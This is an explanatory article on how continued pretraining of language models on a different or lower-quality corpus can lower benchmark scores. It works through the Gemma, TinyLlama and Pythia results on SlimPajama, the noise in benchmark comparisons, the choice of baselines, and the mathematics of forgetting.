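# How continued pretraining on a shifted or lower-quality dataset can degrade a language model's benchmark performance

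## Continued pretraining and how its effects are measured

Continued pretraining is the further training of an already pretrained language model on a large body of text. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but the text is usually different from that used in the first training run. Companies and researchers do this to update a model, to teach it a specialist field or another language, or to restore performance lost when they made it smaller or faster. However, the model can get better at predicting the new text while its scores on standard tests go down. This happened when Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, trained Google's small Gemma 2B model further on a public collection of mostly web text.

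The *starting model* is the model before continued pretraining. The *original corpus* is the text it was first trained on, and the *new corpus* is the text used for continued pretraining. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the two corpora in how often words, topics, formats or styles occur.

### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of T tokens, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to keep models learning, write it as

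L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t and P is the probability the model gave it, given everything before.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91. The loss is their average, 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here about 10, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it had spread its probability evenly over ten tokens. Lower is better for both. A given change in loss always multiplies perplexity by the same factor, so cutting the loss by 0.1 nats takes a perplexity of 10 to about 9, or one of 20 to about 18.

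A model's perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, and further training can lower it on news while raising it on Victorian novels. It also depends on the model's tokenizer. Gemma 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and Pythia 1B, an openly documented research model, has about 50,000, so the one with the lower perplexity on the same text is not necessarily the better predictor. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) recommends measures such as bits per byte, which average the loss over the bytes of the text instead of the tokens. A single model's perplexities before and after further training can still be compared on the same text, as long as its tokenizer stays the same.

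### Why anyone trains a finished model further

Chen and colleagues give two main reasons for continued pretraining, which are that new facts and usages keep appearing and that training from scratch is too expensive to do often. The same cost argument applies to a hospital that wants a model trained heavily on medical text, or to speakers of a language that the original corpus barely covered.

A less obvious reason to continue pretraining is to repair a model after changing its structure, which is known as *uptraining*. The term in its present use goes back to *GQA*, by Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), who credit earlier work by Aran Komatsuzaki and colleagues. Ainslie and colleagues wanted to speed up text generation in transformers, the standard design for language models. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head stores "keys" and "values" for the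 tokens it has already processed. Loading all of these slows generation, so they averaged the key and value weights within groups of heads, giving each group one shared set. They then resumed pretraining for 5% of the original number of steps so that the model could adapt to its new structure. With eight groups, the largest version of Google's T5 model averaged 47.1 across seven tasks, against 47.2 for the unconverted model, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds.

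They did this with T5's original dataset and training setup, so there was no distribution shift. People outside the company that built a model can seldom do the same. Bae and colleagues list Gemma's three-trillion-token corpus as "unreleased". *Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024), which converts transformers into a recurrent design that needs less compute, describes the training data of its starting models, Mistral and Llama 2, as proprietary. Even the company that owns the data may have trouble keeping it, because storage costs money and privacy rules can forbid it. Without the original data, whoever repairs the model has to use a different corpus, cannot measure the loss on the original one, and cannot mix original text back in (a remedy known as replay).

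The meaning of "uptraining" varies. A footnote in *Linearizing Large Language Models* reserves the word for continued training with a modified architecture. Bae and colleagues use it for both their compressed models and unmodified full-size models. These uses share a small number of training tokens. Bae and colleagues train on 15 and 60 billion tokens, which are 0.5% and 2% of Gemma's original pretraining tokens. Here "uptraining" means continued pretraining on that small scale, usually but not always after a change of architecture.

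Training an unmodified model on the same new text shows the effect of the data separately from the effect of a change in architecture. In the linearization paper, Mistral 7B was converted to a recurrent model and trained on another 100 billion tokens. Its average over six benchmarks dropped from 72.4 to 64.0, and more than half of the drop came from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The paper suggests that lower-quality data may explain part of the drop, and that the recurrent design is probably less expressive anyway. Comparing the converted model with the original Mistral cannot separate these two effects, because both the data and the architecture changed.

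Four public corpora recur in this research:

- **C4** is a rule-filtered collection of English web pages that Google researchers built for T5.
- **The Pile**, from the research group EleutherAI, combines 22 sources, among them scientific papers, books, code and web pages. It is the original corpus of the Pythia models.
- **RedPajama** is an open imitation of the training data that Meta described for its LLaMA models.
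- **SlimPajama** is a cleaned and deduplicated version of RedPajama. Most of it is web text, with some code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and Stack Exchange posts.

### How benchmarks turn probabilities into scores

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. A model that has only been pretrained only continues text, so researchers must phrase each question as text to continue. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains just the question and perhaps a description of the task. In a few-shot test, solved examples come before the question, and *LLaMA* (2023) uses between 1 and 64 of them. *Few-shot accuracy* is the share of questions the model answers correctly in a few-shot test.

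HellaSwag is a typical multiple-choice benchmark. Each item describes a situation, such as a woman chasing a dog around outside to give it a bath, and offers four endings. One ending is real, and a language model wrote the other three. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) kept the generated endings that fooled a classifier but not people. Humans pick the right ending 95.6% of the time, and random guessing gets 25%.

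The evaluation software infers the model's choice from log-probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues describe. It appends each candidate answer to the prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's answer. This rule puts long answers at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the sum. For example, an ending with five tokens and a total of −10 loses to one with five more tokens and a total of −15 if the scores are averaged per token (−2 against −1.5), but wins on the raw totals. Many evaluations therefore divide the total by the answer's length in tokens, characters or bytes, and the choice of normalisation can change the score.

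ARC works the same way with 7,787 real school science questions. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) put a question in the Challenge set only if two simple methods, one based on text retrieval and one on word co-occurrence, both got it wrong. The rest form the Easy set.

LAMBADA instead tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, with no candidates to compare. For *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected passages from novels, choosing ones whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In one, a narrator begs Sergei to leave the chains off, and the text stops after he "put down the", leaving out the word "chains". An exact match requires every token of the right word to be the model's most probable token at its position.

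Solved examples in the prompt help considerably on LAMBADA, since nothing else there shows that exactly one word should follow. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, adding examples raised the model's LAMBADA accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, but its HellaSwag accuracy only from 78.9% to 79.3%. Memorization may also affect LAMBADA scores. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), GPT-3's developers estimated that 57% of the LAMBADA test examples appeared in the model's training set. A score that depends partly on memorized novels could plausibly fall when the new corpus contains fewer of them.

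Question format can greatly change a model's benchmark score even when its knowledge stays the same. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy. The model got 72.4% when the software scored the full text of each answer, but only 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when the prompt listed the answers and the software scored only the letters A to D. A falling benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge until researchers have tested the model in another format.

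Rankings of training corpora also depend on the evaluation setup. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) used two reasonable-looking setups to score six Norwegian models that differed only in their training corpus. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the corpus that ranked best under one setup ranked worst under the other.

Accuracy also hides gradual change. Each question is scored 0 or 1, so the probability of the right answer can fall a lot without changing the score, until a wrong answer becomes more probable. Qian and colleagues find that the probability of the correct answer is more informative than accuracy for small models, and that accuracy becomes about as informative as models grow.

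### When a difference is noise

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might have written, and a small sample gives a rough estimate. For a score S on N questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N)

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared this noise with the variation caused by a model's random starting values. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, changing only those values, and measured how much their scores varied.

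| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | 95% interval | Standard deviation across the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | ±0.93 | 0.21 |
| PIQA (everyday physics, two choices) | 1,838 | 76.9 | ±1.99 | 0.41 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | ±2.74 | 0.80 |

The interval is too wide for a before-and-after comparison, because both versions of the model answer the same questions. The standard error of the change depends on how many answers flip. Suppose further training turns 60 ARC-Challenge answers from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right. The score falls by 1.0 point. The standard error is the square root of the 108 flips divided by the 1,165 questions, or 0.9 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. On HellaSwag, if 500 answers become wrong and 400 become right, the score also falls by about 1.0 point, but the standard error is only 0.3 points.

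Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, found that results on individual questions from HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge varied more between training runs of a small model than results on questions from the other benchmarks they examined. The HellaSwag score in the table is presumably steady because it averages results from ten thousand questions.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports the experiment closest to continued pretraining in an appendix. It takes one model at 90% of its training and finishes the run three times, each time on a separate portion of the data. The three ARC-Easy scores were 75.1, 73.9 and 73.8, and the HellaSwag scores were 66.7, 67.5 and 67.5. A score on a single benchmark can therefore change by about a point even when the kind of text stays the same. The average over ten tasks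 varied by only 0.2 points, with scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Three runs are few, but they suggest that a one-point fall in a broad average deserves more attention than a one-point fall on ARC-Easy.

Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next during training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) finds that these fluctuations can be large even on benchmarks with little statistical noise, such as the yes-or-no test BoolQ. Most studies of continued pretraining report only the final checkpoint of one run, but a steady decline over several checkpoints is better evidence of degradation than a single low score.

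### Forgetting

*Forgetting* occurs when further training makes a model worse at something it did well at the start. Researchers call a sharp fall in performance catastrophic forgetting. Both a change of text and re-warming can cause forgetting. Re-warming means raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) again after it has decayed to a low value.

Failing to learn the new corpus is a separate problem from forgetting, and its symptom is that the loss on that corpus stays high. A model can learn the new corpus well and still forget a great deal, or it can learn almost nothing and forget nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires at least two measurements, one on held-out text from the new corpus and one on something the starting model could already do.

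A benchmark can show degradation only if the model scored above chance before continued pretraining. The ten models studied by Madaan and colleagues averaged 25.9% on the standard form of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so further training could hardly lower their scores. Changes to the architecture also make the effects of training harder to measure. When engineers merge attention heads or replace the attention mechanism, the model loses ability before any further training, and the training that follows may restore some abilities while reducing others.

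## Scores of three models before and after further training on SlimPajama

Bae and colleagues measured degradation only because they needed a fair comparison for their method of shrinking language models. The method keeps half of a model's layers, runs the text through them twice, and then restores some of the lost ability with further training on SlimPajama. As a control, they gave unaltered full-size models the same training.

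Bae and colleagues chose three models that had trained on very different amounts of data. Gemma 2B had trained on three trillion tokens and Pythia 1B on 300 billion. TinyLlama 1.1B's full training run also used three trillion tokens, but they took an early checkpoint to study an undertrained model. That checkpoint had trained on 105 billion tokens: 73 billion from SlimPajama and 32 billion from Starcoderdata, a collection of program code.

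Each model had one training run of 15 billion SlimPajama tokens and one of 60 billion, or roughly 7,500 and 30,000 steps at about 2 million tokens per batch. The learning rate rose to 0.0002 over the first 200 steps of the short run, or the first 800 of the long one, and then declined along a cosine curve. All three models had the same settings.

### Few-shot accuracy

Two of the seven benchmarks, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, are new in this section. In WinoGrande, the model picks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions with four options. The table gives each model's scores before further training and after 15 and 60 billion more tokens.

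| Benchmark | Gemma, start | Gemma, +15B | Gemma, +60B | TinyLlama, start | TinyLlama, +15B | TinyLlama, +60B | Pythia, start | Pythia, +15B | Pythia, +60B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 63.1 | 63.5 | 60.3 | 43.3 | 49.2 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| HellaSwag | 71.4 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| PIQA | 78.1 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
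| WinoGrande | 65.0 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.7 | 28.2 | 27.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 40.2 | 42.6 | 39.6 | 29.2 | 32.2 | 32.8 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Average | 61.7 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 43.3 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.6 |

After 60 billion tokens of further training, Gemma's average score had fallen by 3.1 points and TinyLlama's had risen by 4.1. Pythia's had changed by only 0.2 points, which is no bigger than the spread between the three near-identical runs in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*.

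More than half of Gemma's loss comes from the two ARC sets. The drop on ARC-Easy, from 72.3 to 64.9, is too large to be due to chance. With 2,376 test questions, the standard error of the change would be only 2.1 points even if every answer had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

All seven of Gemma's scores were lower after 60 billion tokens than at the start, but the decline was less regular than Bae and colleagues suggest when they write that "all few-shot performance metrics gradually decreased". After 15 billion tokens, LAMBADA had risen from 63.1 to 63.5 and OpenBookQA from 40.2 to 42.6, and WinoGrande did not fall any further between 15 and 60 billion. The two rises are probably noise. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so a rise of 2.4 points means 12 more right answers.

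Pythia's average stayed flat after further training because larger changes on individual benchmarks cancelled out. Its LAMBADA score fell by 4.5 points, or about 230 of the 5,153 passages, while WinoGrande rose by 2.0 points and HellaSwag by 1.1.

### Perplexity

Bae and colleagues also measured perplexity on held-out text from SlimPajama, RedPajama, and PG19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books published before 1919.

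| Model | Further tokens | SlimPajama | RedPajama | PG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 11.46 | 8.18 | 13.52 |
| | 15 billion | 10.76 | 8.47 | 13.08 |
| | 60 billion | 10.58 | 8.44 | 12.71 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | none | 12.26 | 9.37 | 11.94 |
| | 15 billion | 9.87 | 8.24 | 10.73 |
| | 60 billion | 9.59 | 8.12 | 10.42 |
| Pythia 1B | none | 15.68 | 9.90 | 12.05 |
| | 15 billion | 13.46 | 9.95 | 13.38 |
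| | 60 billion | 12.83 | 9.76 | 13.57 |

All three models got better at predicting SlimPajama, so Gemma's scores fell even though it learned the new corpus. Gemma even improved on PG19, yet it got worse at predicting the last word of LAMBADA's passages from novels. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, whereas a benchmark score depends on only a few, so one can improve while the other gets worse.

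Pythia's perplexity on PG19 rose from 12.05 to 13.57, with most of the rise in the first 15 billion tokens. This is the clearest forgetting in the table. A likely cause is that books make up a larger share of the Pile, which includes PG19, than of SlimPajama. The drop on LAMBADA is consistent with this explanation.

Gemma's perplexity on RedPajama rose slightly, which is odd because SlimPajama is a cleaned version of RedPajama. All three models have much lower perplexity on RedPajama, perhaps because its test text still contains the kind of repetitive passages that the cleaning removed. Gemma may have become a little worse at predicting these passages.

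### Testing the explanation

Bae and colleagues attribute the lower scores of Gemma and Pythia to SlimPajama being lower in quality than the text those models were first trained on, and different from it. They attribute TinyLlama's improvement to its earlier training on SlimPajama, which meant that the further training involved no distribution shift. Bae's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), repeats the table with the same interpretation. This interpretation is plausible, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

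TinyLlama would probably have improved on almost any reasonable text. In its original training run, its average on these seven benchmarks rose from 43.3 at 105 billion tokens to 47.1 at 503 billion, 49.3 at one trillion and 53.1 at three trillion. The speed of the improvement is more surprising, because Bae and colleagues got TinyLlama to 47.4 with 60 billion further tokens, while the original run took about 400 billion to go from 43.3 to 47.1.

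Familiar text cannot explain that difference, because the original run also used SlimPajama. However, Bae and colleagues left out the separate code corpus, which had supplied 30% of TinyLlama's earlier tokens. This small distribution shift probably helped, since none of the seven benchmarks involves programming. The short runs also ended at a low learning rate, which usually brings a quick drop in loss, while the original run was still early in its schedule.

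Corpus distance alone does not easily explain Pythia's results. Pythia's loss on SlimPajama fell by 0.20 nats, against 0.08 for Gemma, yet Pythia kept its average score and Gemma lost three points. The drop in loss is a crude measure of distance, because the models split text into different tokens and because undertraining also affects it. TinyLlama's loss fell by 0.25 nats on a corpus it had already been trained on, because it had not been trained for long enough. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that SlimPajama was especially unfamiliar to Gemma.

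Data quality fits the pattern better. If SlimPajama is about as good as the Pile but worse than Google's corpus, Pythia's scores should hold steady and Gemma's should fall, as they did. But outsiders cannot inspect Google's corpus, and even the paper's authors, most of whom worked at Google, call it only "potentially well-curated". They did not rate either corpus with a quality filter or rubric, so "lower quality" is an inference that seems to rest partly on the scores it is supposed to explain.

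Bae and colleagues also took the full-size models they had already trained on 60 billion tokens and trained them on 15 billion more, again from SlimPajama. They report the results in an appendix to the same paper. Gemma's average fell again, from 58.6 to 57.3, and this time its perplexity on SlimPajama also got worse, rising from 10.58 to 11.03.

A mismatch between corpora cannot explain why a model gets worse at predicting the corpus it is training on. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Bae and colleagues kept their earlier settings for this stage, so the rate presumably rose back to 0.0002 after having declined, and such re-warming can undo part of what a model has learned. Pythia had the same training, but its SlimPajama perplexity barely changed (12.83 before, 12.86 after) and its average score rose from 48.6 to 49.3. Gemma is larger and had trained on ten times as many tokens,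 which may have made it more sensitive. These are single runs, but they make it hard to attribute all of Gemma's decline to the text.

Gemma was also the only one of the three models whose further training used shorter sequences than its original training. Google had trained it on sequences of up to about 8,000 tokens, and Bae and colleagues used 2,048, the same length as in TinyLlama's and Pythia's original training. This probably mattered less than the learning rate, because the benchmark prompts are mostly short.

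The experiment lacks an important control, which is a well-trained, full-size model trained further on its own original corpus at the same learning rate. If that model also lost three points, the new text probably wouldn't be the cause. Bae and colleagues did train two smaller Pythia models further on their original corpus, the Pile, but only after shrinking them. The smallest one, with 160 million parameters, scored slightly higher than its full-size original (35.6 against 34.5) despite having half the layers. Without a full-size control, we can't tell how much of that gain came from the extra training.

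### Choosing a baseline

Because Gemma's scores fell, Bae and colleagues had to choose whether to compare their compressed models with the original full-size Gemma or the one that had been through the same further training. They chose the latter. They reasoned that SlimPajama probably limits how well any model trained on it can do, so a compressed model should not have to match the original score when the full-size model's own score fell after the same training.

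Bae and colleagues' best compressed Gemma has 1.6 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, compared with 2 billion in the original. It shares layers between the two passes and adds small correction matrices that differ between them. After 60 billion tokens of training, it averaged 58.4. The original Gemma scored 61.7, and 58.6 after the further training on SlimPajama. Bae and colleagues describe their compressed model as on par with "the original model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens", but they give the original's score as 58.6 instead of 61.7.

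Both comparisons are useful. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of layer sharing should compare two models with the same further training, where sharing lowers the score by 0.2 points. Someone choosing a model to put on a server can download the original Gemma, which scores 3.3 points higher than the compressed version.

For TinyLlama, unlike the other two models, Bae and colleagues used the original checkpoint as the baseline, reasoning that it had already trained on SlimPajama for slightly longer than their own runs.

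| Model | Original average | After 60 billion further tokens | Baseline used | Largest compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 | 58.6 | further-trained | 58.4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 43.3 | 47.4 | original | 45.9 |
| Pythia 1B | 48.8 | 48.6 | further-trained | 47.0 |

Each row uses the lower of the two available scores as the baseline. This choice matters most for TinyLlama, whose compressed version scores 2.6 points higher than the original checkpoint but 1.5 points lower than the full-size model with the same further training.

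A further-trained baseline can also get worse with longer training, which makes the loss from compression look smaller. Bae and colleagues trained a compressed Gemma with half the layers and no correction matrices. It averaged 51.7 after 15 billion tokens and 53.4 after 60 billion, while the full-size model fell from 60.1 to 58.6. The gap shrank from 8.4 points to 5.2, and nearly half of that reduction came from the full-size model's decline.

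The scores of 58.4 and 58.6 are also not quite comparable, because the compressed model, unlike the full-size baseline, was trained with distillation. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. The teacher here was a full-size Gemma that had been further trained on 15 billion SlimPajama tokens and had an average score of 60.1.

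*Linearizing Large Language Models* gives no further-trained baseline for its recurrent version of Mistral 7B. The recurrent model scored 34.2 on MMLU after training on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, compared with 62.4 for the original Mistral. This drop is much larger than Gemma's, but without a further-trained baseline it can't be attributed to the data alone.

Most of Mistral's loss probably came instead from the replacement of its attention mechanism, which further training then partly repaired. The converted Mistral scored 28.0 on MMLU after 20 billion tokens and gained 6 points over the next 80 billion. Its average over six benchmarks also rose, from 61.2 to 64.0, whereas Gemma's scores fell with more training. Mistral's learning rate was also much lower, starting at 0.00003 and falling to 0.00001.

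It is still unclear why the converted model scores so far below the original. The same paper compares small models trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and there the recurrent design scored only slightly lower than an ordinary transformer, with 54.7 against 55.9 on HellaSwag and 59.6 against 60.4 on ARC-Easy. But that comparison leaves out MMLU, where the researchers suspect recurrent models are particularly weak because they are poor at learning from examples in the prompt. They also trained Mamba, another recurrent design, from scratch on 1.2 trillion RefinedWeb tokens, and it scored only 33.3 on MMLU. Mamba and the converted Mistral share both the corpus and a recurrent structure, so their similar scores do not show which of the two is responsible. Training an unconverted Mistral on the same 100 billion tokens would have helped to separate the two effects.

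### The same control in other projects

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, trained an unconverted Mistral model further, and its average score did not fall. The NVIDIA team wanted to compress Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B without access to either model's original training data. Their method removes parts of a model, then trains the smaller model by distillation, with the full model as the teacher. The original models were poor teachers on NVIDIA's own dataset, possibly because its token frequencies differ from those in the original data. So before distillation, the team trained the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the new dataset, a step they call teacher correction.

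The results for Mistral NeMo were mixed:

- MMLU rose from 69.0 to 70.1, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, from 42.6 to 47.9. WinoGrande and HellaSwag rose by half a point or less.
- ARC-Challenge fell from 65.1 to 62.3. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a summarisation benchmark each fell by 1.5 points, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell by 0.7.
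- HumanEval, another programming test, stayed at 23.8.

The average over all nine was 56.4 both before and after the further training. Sreenivas and colleagues call the effect minor and suspect that the pattern of gains and losses reflects the dataset's contents.

Mistral NeMo may have done better than Gemma for several reasons. NVIDIA had curated its corpus for continued training, the learning rate peaked at one-fifth of the model's original maximum, and the model is about six times the size of Gemma 2B. The comparison shows that training on 100 billion tokens of different text doesn't always lower a model's average score, but it can't show which of these factors was responsible because they all changed at once.

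A model can lose points on a benchmark and still become a better teacher for a smaller model. In the training curves, the 8-billion-parameter student did clearly better with the corrected Mistral NeMo as its teacher than with the original. The student finished with 64.4 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 62.3 for the corrected teacher and 65.1 for the original. The correction was meant to make the teacher's predictions more useful on NVIDIA's text, and the slightly lower ARC score did little harm to that purpose.

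*Bolmo* (2025) reports a result closer to Gemma's. The project converted Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to read and write bytes instead of tokens. The researchers first trained new input and output parts to imitate the original model while its main layers stayed frozen, then trained everything together. As a control, they trained an unconverted Olmo 3 on the same data with the same settings. The control model generally got worse, although its understanding of how words are spelled improved.

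The researchers suggest two causes: a narrower mix of data and a training procedure that did not suit the model. Bae and colleagues do not mention the second in their account of Gemma. Olmo's training data is also public, so in principle anyone could measure how much the new mix differed from the original, which nobody outside Google can do for Gemma.

Another version of the control gives both models the same amount of computation instead of the same number of tokens. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. It converts TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama models of about a billion parameters so that they run a block of layers repeatedly. The converted models need more computation per token, so an unconverted model can train on more text with the same total computation. In experiments on mathematical text,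 the converted models still solved more problems than the unconverted ones, with fewer parameters.

Further training lowered Gemma's general scores. When this happens, an equal-compute control could exaggerate the benefit of conversion, because the unconverted model gets more of the harmful training. On mathematics, where the extra text is likely to help, equal compute instead puts the converted model at a disadvantage.

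McLeish and colleagues' conversion removes some layers, so they first trained the model through a "healing" period on text chosen to keep the distribution shift small. They moved on to mathematical text only once the model had recovered its general language ability. The converted models then improved at mathematics while keeping high accuracy on a broad set of language benchmarks.

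## Why learning a new distribution raises the loss on the old one

Training Pythia on SlimPajama made it better at predicting SlimPajama and worse at predicting old books. These changes are connected because a model's probabilities for the next word always add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. The connection is limited, though, because much of what a model learns about new text need not change its predictions on old text.

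### The cost of switching completely

Suppose that P is the true distribution of next words in the original corpus and q is the distribution that the model outputs. The model's expected loss on old text is

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖q)

The first term, H(P) = −Σ P(w) log P(w), is the entropy of the old text. Even a perfect predictor would have this much loss, because the context rarely determines which word comes next. The second term, KL(P‖q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w)/q(w)], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting with q instead of P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Further training cannot change the entropy of the old text, so any rise in the loss on that text is a rise in the divergence. A model that fits a new distribution Q exactly has a loss of H(P) + KL(P‖Q) on the old text.

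In an example with a vocabulary of three words, the words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the old text and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in the new text. A model that fits the old text perfectly has a loss of 0.802 nats on it. If the model then changes to fit the new text perfectly, its loss on the old text rises to 1.500 nats and its perplexity rises from 2.23 to 4.48. The first word adds 0.877 nats to the loss because it still makes up 70% of the old text but the model now gives it a probability of only 0.2. The third word reduces the loss by 0.179 nats because the model now gives it a higher probability.

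Most of the increase in loss on P comes late in the shift from P to Q. The table shows the losses of a model that is a mixture of P and Q as the weight moves from P to Q.

| Share of Q in the blend | Loss on old text | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.802 | 1.775 |
| 10% | 0.813 | 1.546 |
| 50% | 0.986 | 1.111 |
| 90% | 1.352 | 0.958 |
| 100% | 1.500 | 0.950 |

The first tenth of the switch lowers the loss on new text by 0.228 nats and raises the loss on old text by only 0.011. The last tenth lowers the loss on new text by 0.008 nats and raises the loss on old text by 0.148.

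### How context keeps two distributions apart

The three-word model has to use a single distribution in every context. A real language model gives a different distribution for each context, and its loss on old text depends only on its predictions in contexts that occur in old text. After half a sentence of Spanish, the next word is almost certainly Spanish. A model can learn this without changing what it predicts after half a sentence of English.

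Even so, training on new text alone gives a model no reason to keep the old distribution. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study an idealised model that already represents both distributions separately. It gives a weight β to the old distribution and 1 − β to the new one. If the two kinds of text never overlap, the loss on new text, apart from its fixed entropy, is

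log [1/(1 − β)] + KL(new text‖model's new component)

Training on new text drives β towards zero, because the first term gets smaller as β falls. The old component can stay perfectly accurate throughout, but the model stops using it.

This kind of forgetting may raise the average loss only slightly. If β applies to whole documents and has fallen to 0.001, the total loss on an old document rises by log 1000, or 6.9 nats. Most of that increase falls on the first few words, before the context makes clear which kind of document it is. In a 1,000-token document, the average loss per token rises by only 0.007 nats.

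In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had to account for the same effect when measuring forgetting in small models, so they started every sequence with a marker that identified its corpus. An ordinary start marker would not have indicated which distribution the next token came from, so the measured loss on the old corpus would have risen even if the model had lost no information. A rise in loss on short passages can therefore exaggerate how much a model has forgotten.

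When the two corpora continue the same text differently, the model cannot tell from context which continuation to predict. For example, Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022 and Astana before and after. A model trained on text from 2015 and then on text from 2020 sees "The capital of Kazakhstan is" followed first by "Astana" and later by "Nur-Sultan", often with nothing earlier in the text to indicate the date. Differences in style can cause the same problem, for example if science questions are followed by textbook explanations in one corpus and jokes in the other. Conflict also arises because unrelated subjects share parameters and a model can store only a limited amount.

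### What a training step does to the old loss

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers). In the simplest form of training, a step on a batch of new text changes the parameters by −η × g_new, where η is the learning rate and g_new is the gradient of the loss on that batch. To a first approximation, the loss on old text then changes by

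−η × (g_old · g_new)

Here g_old is the gradient of the old loss, and the dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the dot product is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the step lowers the new loss but raises the old one, which researchers call gradient interference. Two unrelated subjects can interfere because the same parameters help predict both.

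After a long pretraining run, g_old is close to zero, because reducing the old loss until it levels off is what the pretraining did. The first-order term then nearly disappears, and curvature matters more. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in the old loss as

½ × Δᵀ H Δ

where Δ is the total change in the parameters and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. This is half the squared distance that the parameters have moved, multiplied by the curvature in the direction of movement. Moving twice as far does four times the damage. The direction can matter even more. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a move of 0.1 costs 0.5 nats in the first and 0.005 in the second.

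The same curvature explains why the first tenth of the switch in the three-word example raises the old loss so little. The model starts at the minimum of the old loss, where the surface is almost flat, while the new loss slopes steeply at that point.

If a model is still far from a minimum when continued pretraining begins, its loss on the old distribution can fall while it trains on the new one. TinyLlama's early checkpoint was probably in this position. Pretraining minimizes the average loss over books, code and web pages, so the loss on some of these can still fall even at a minimum of the average. Further training can lower the loss on one kind of text and raise it on another, which may be why Gemma got better at predicting old books while its benchmark scores fell.

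A small step on new text may also lower the loss on old text, but a large enough step in the same direction raises it, because the first-order gain grows in proportion to the step size while the damage from curvature grows with its square. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found this limit by trying steps of different sizes and checking the loss, which avoids computing the huge Hessian.

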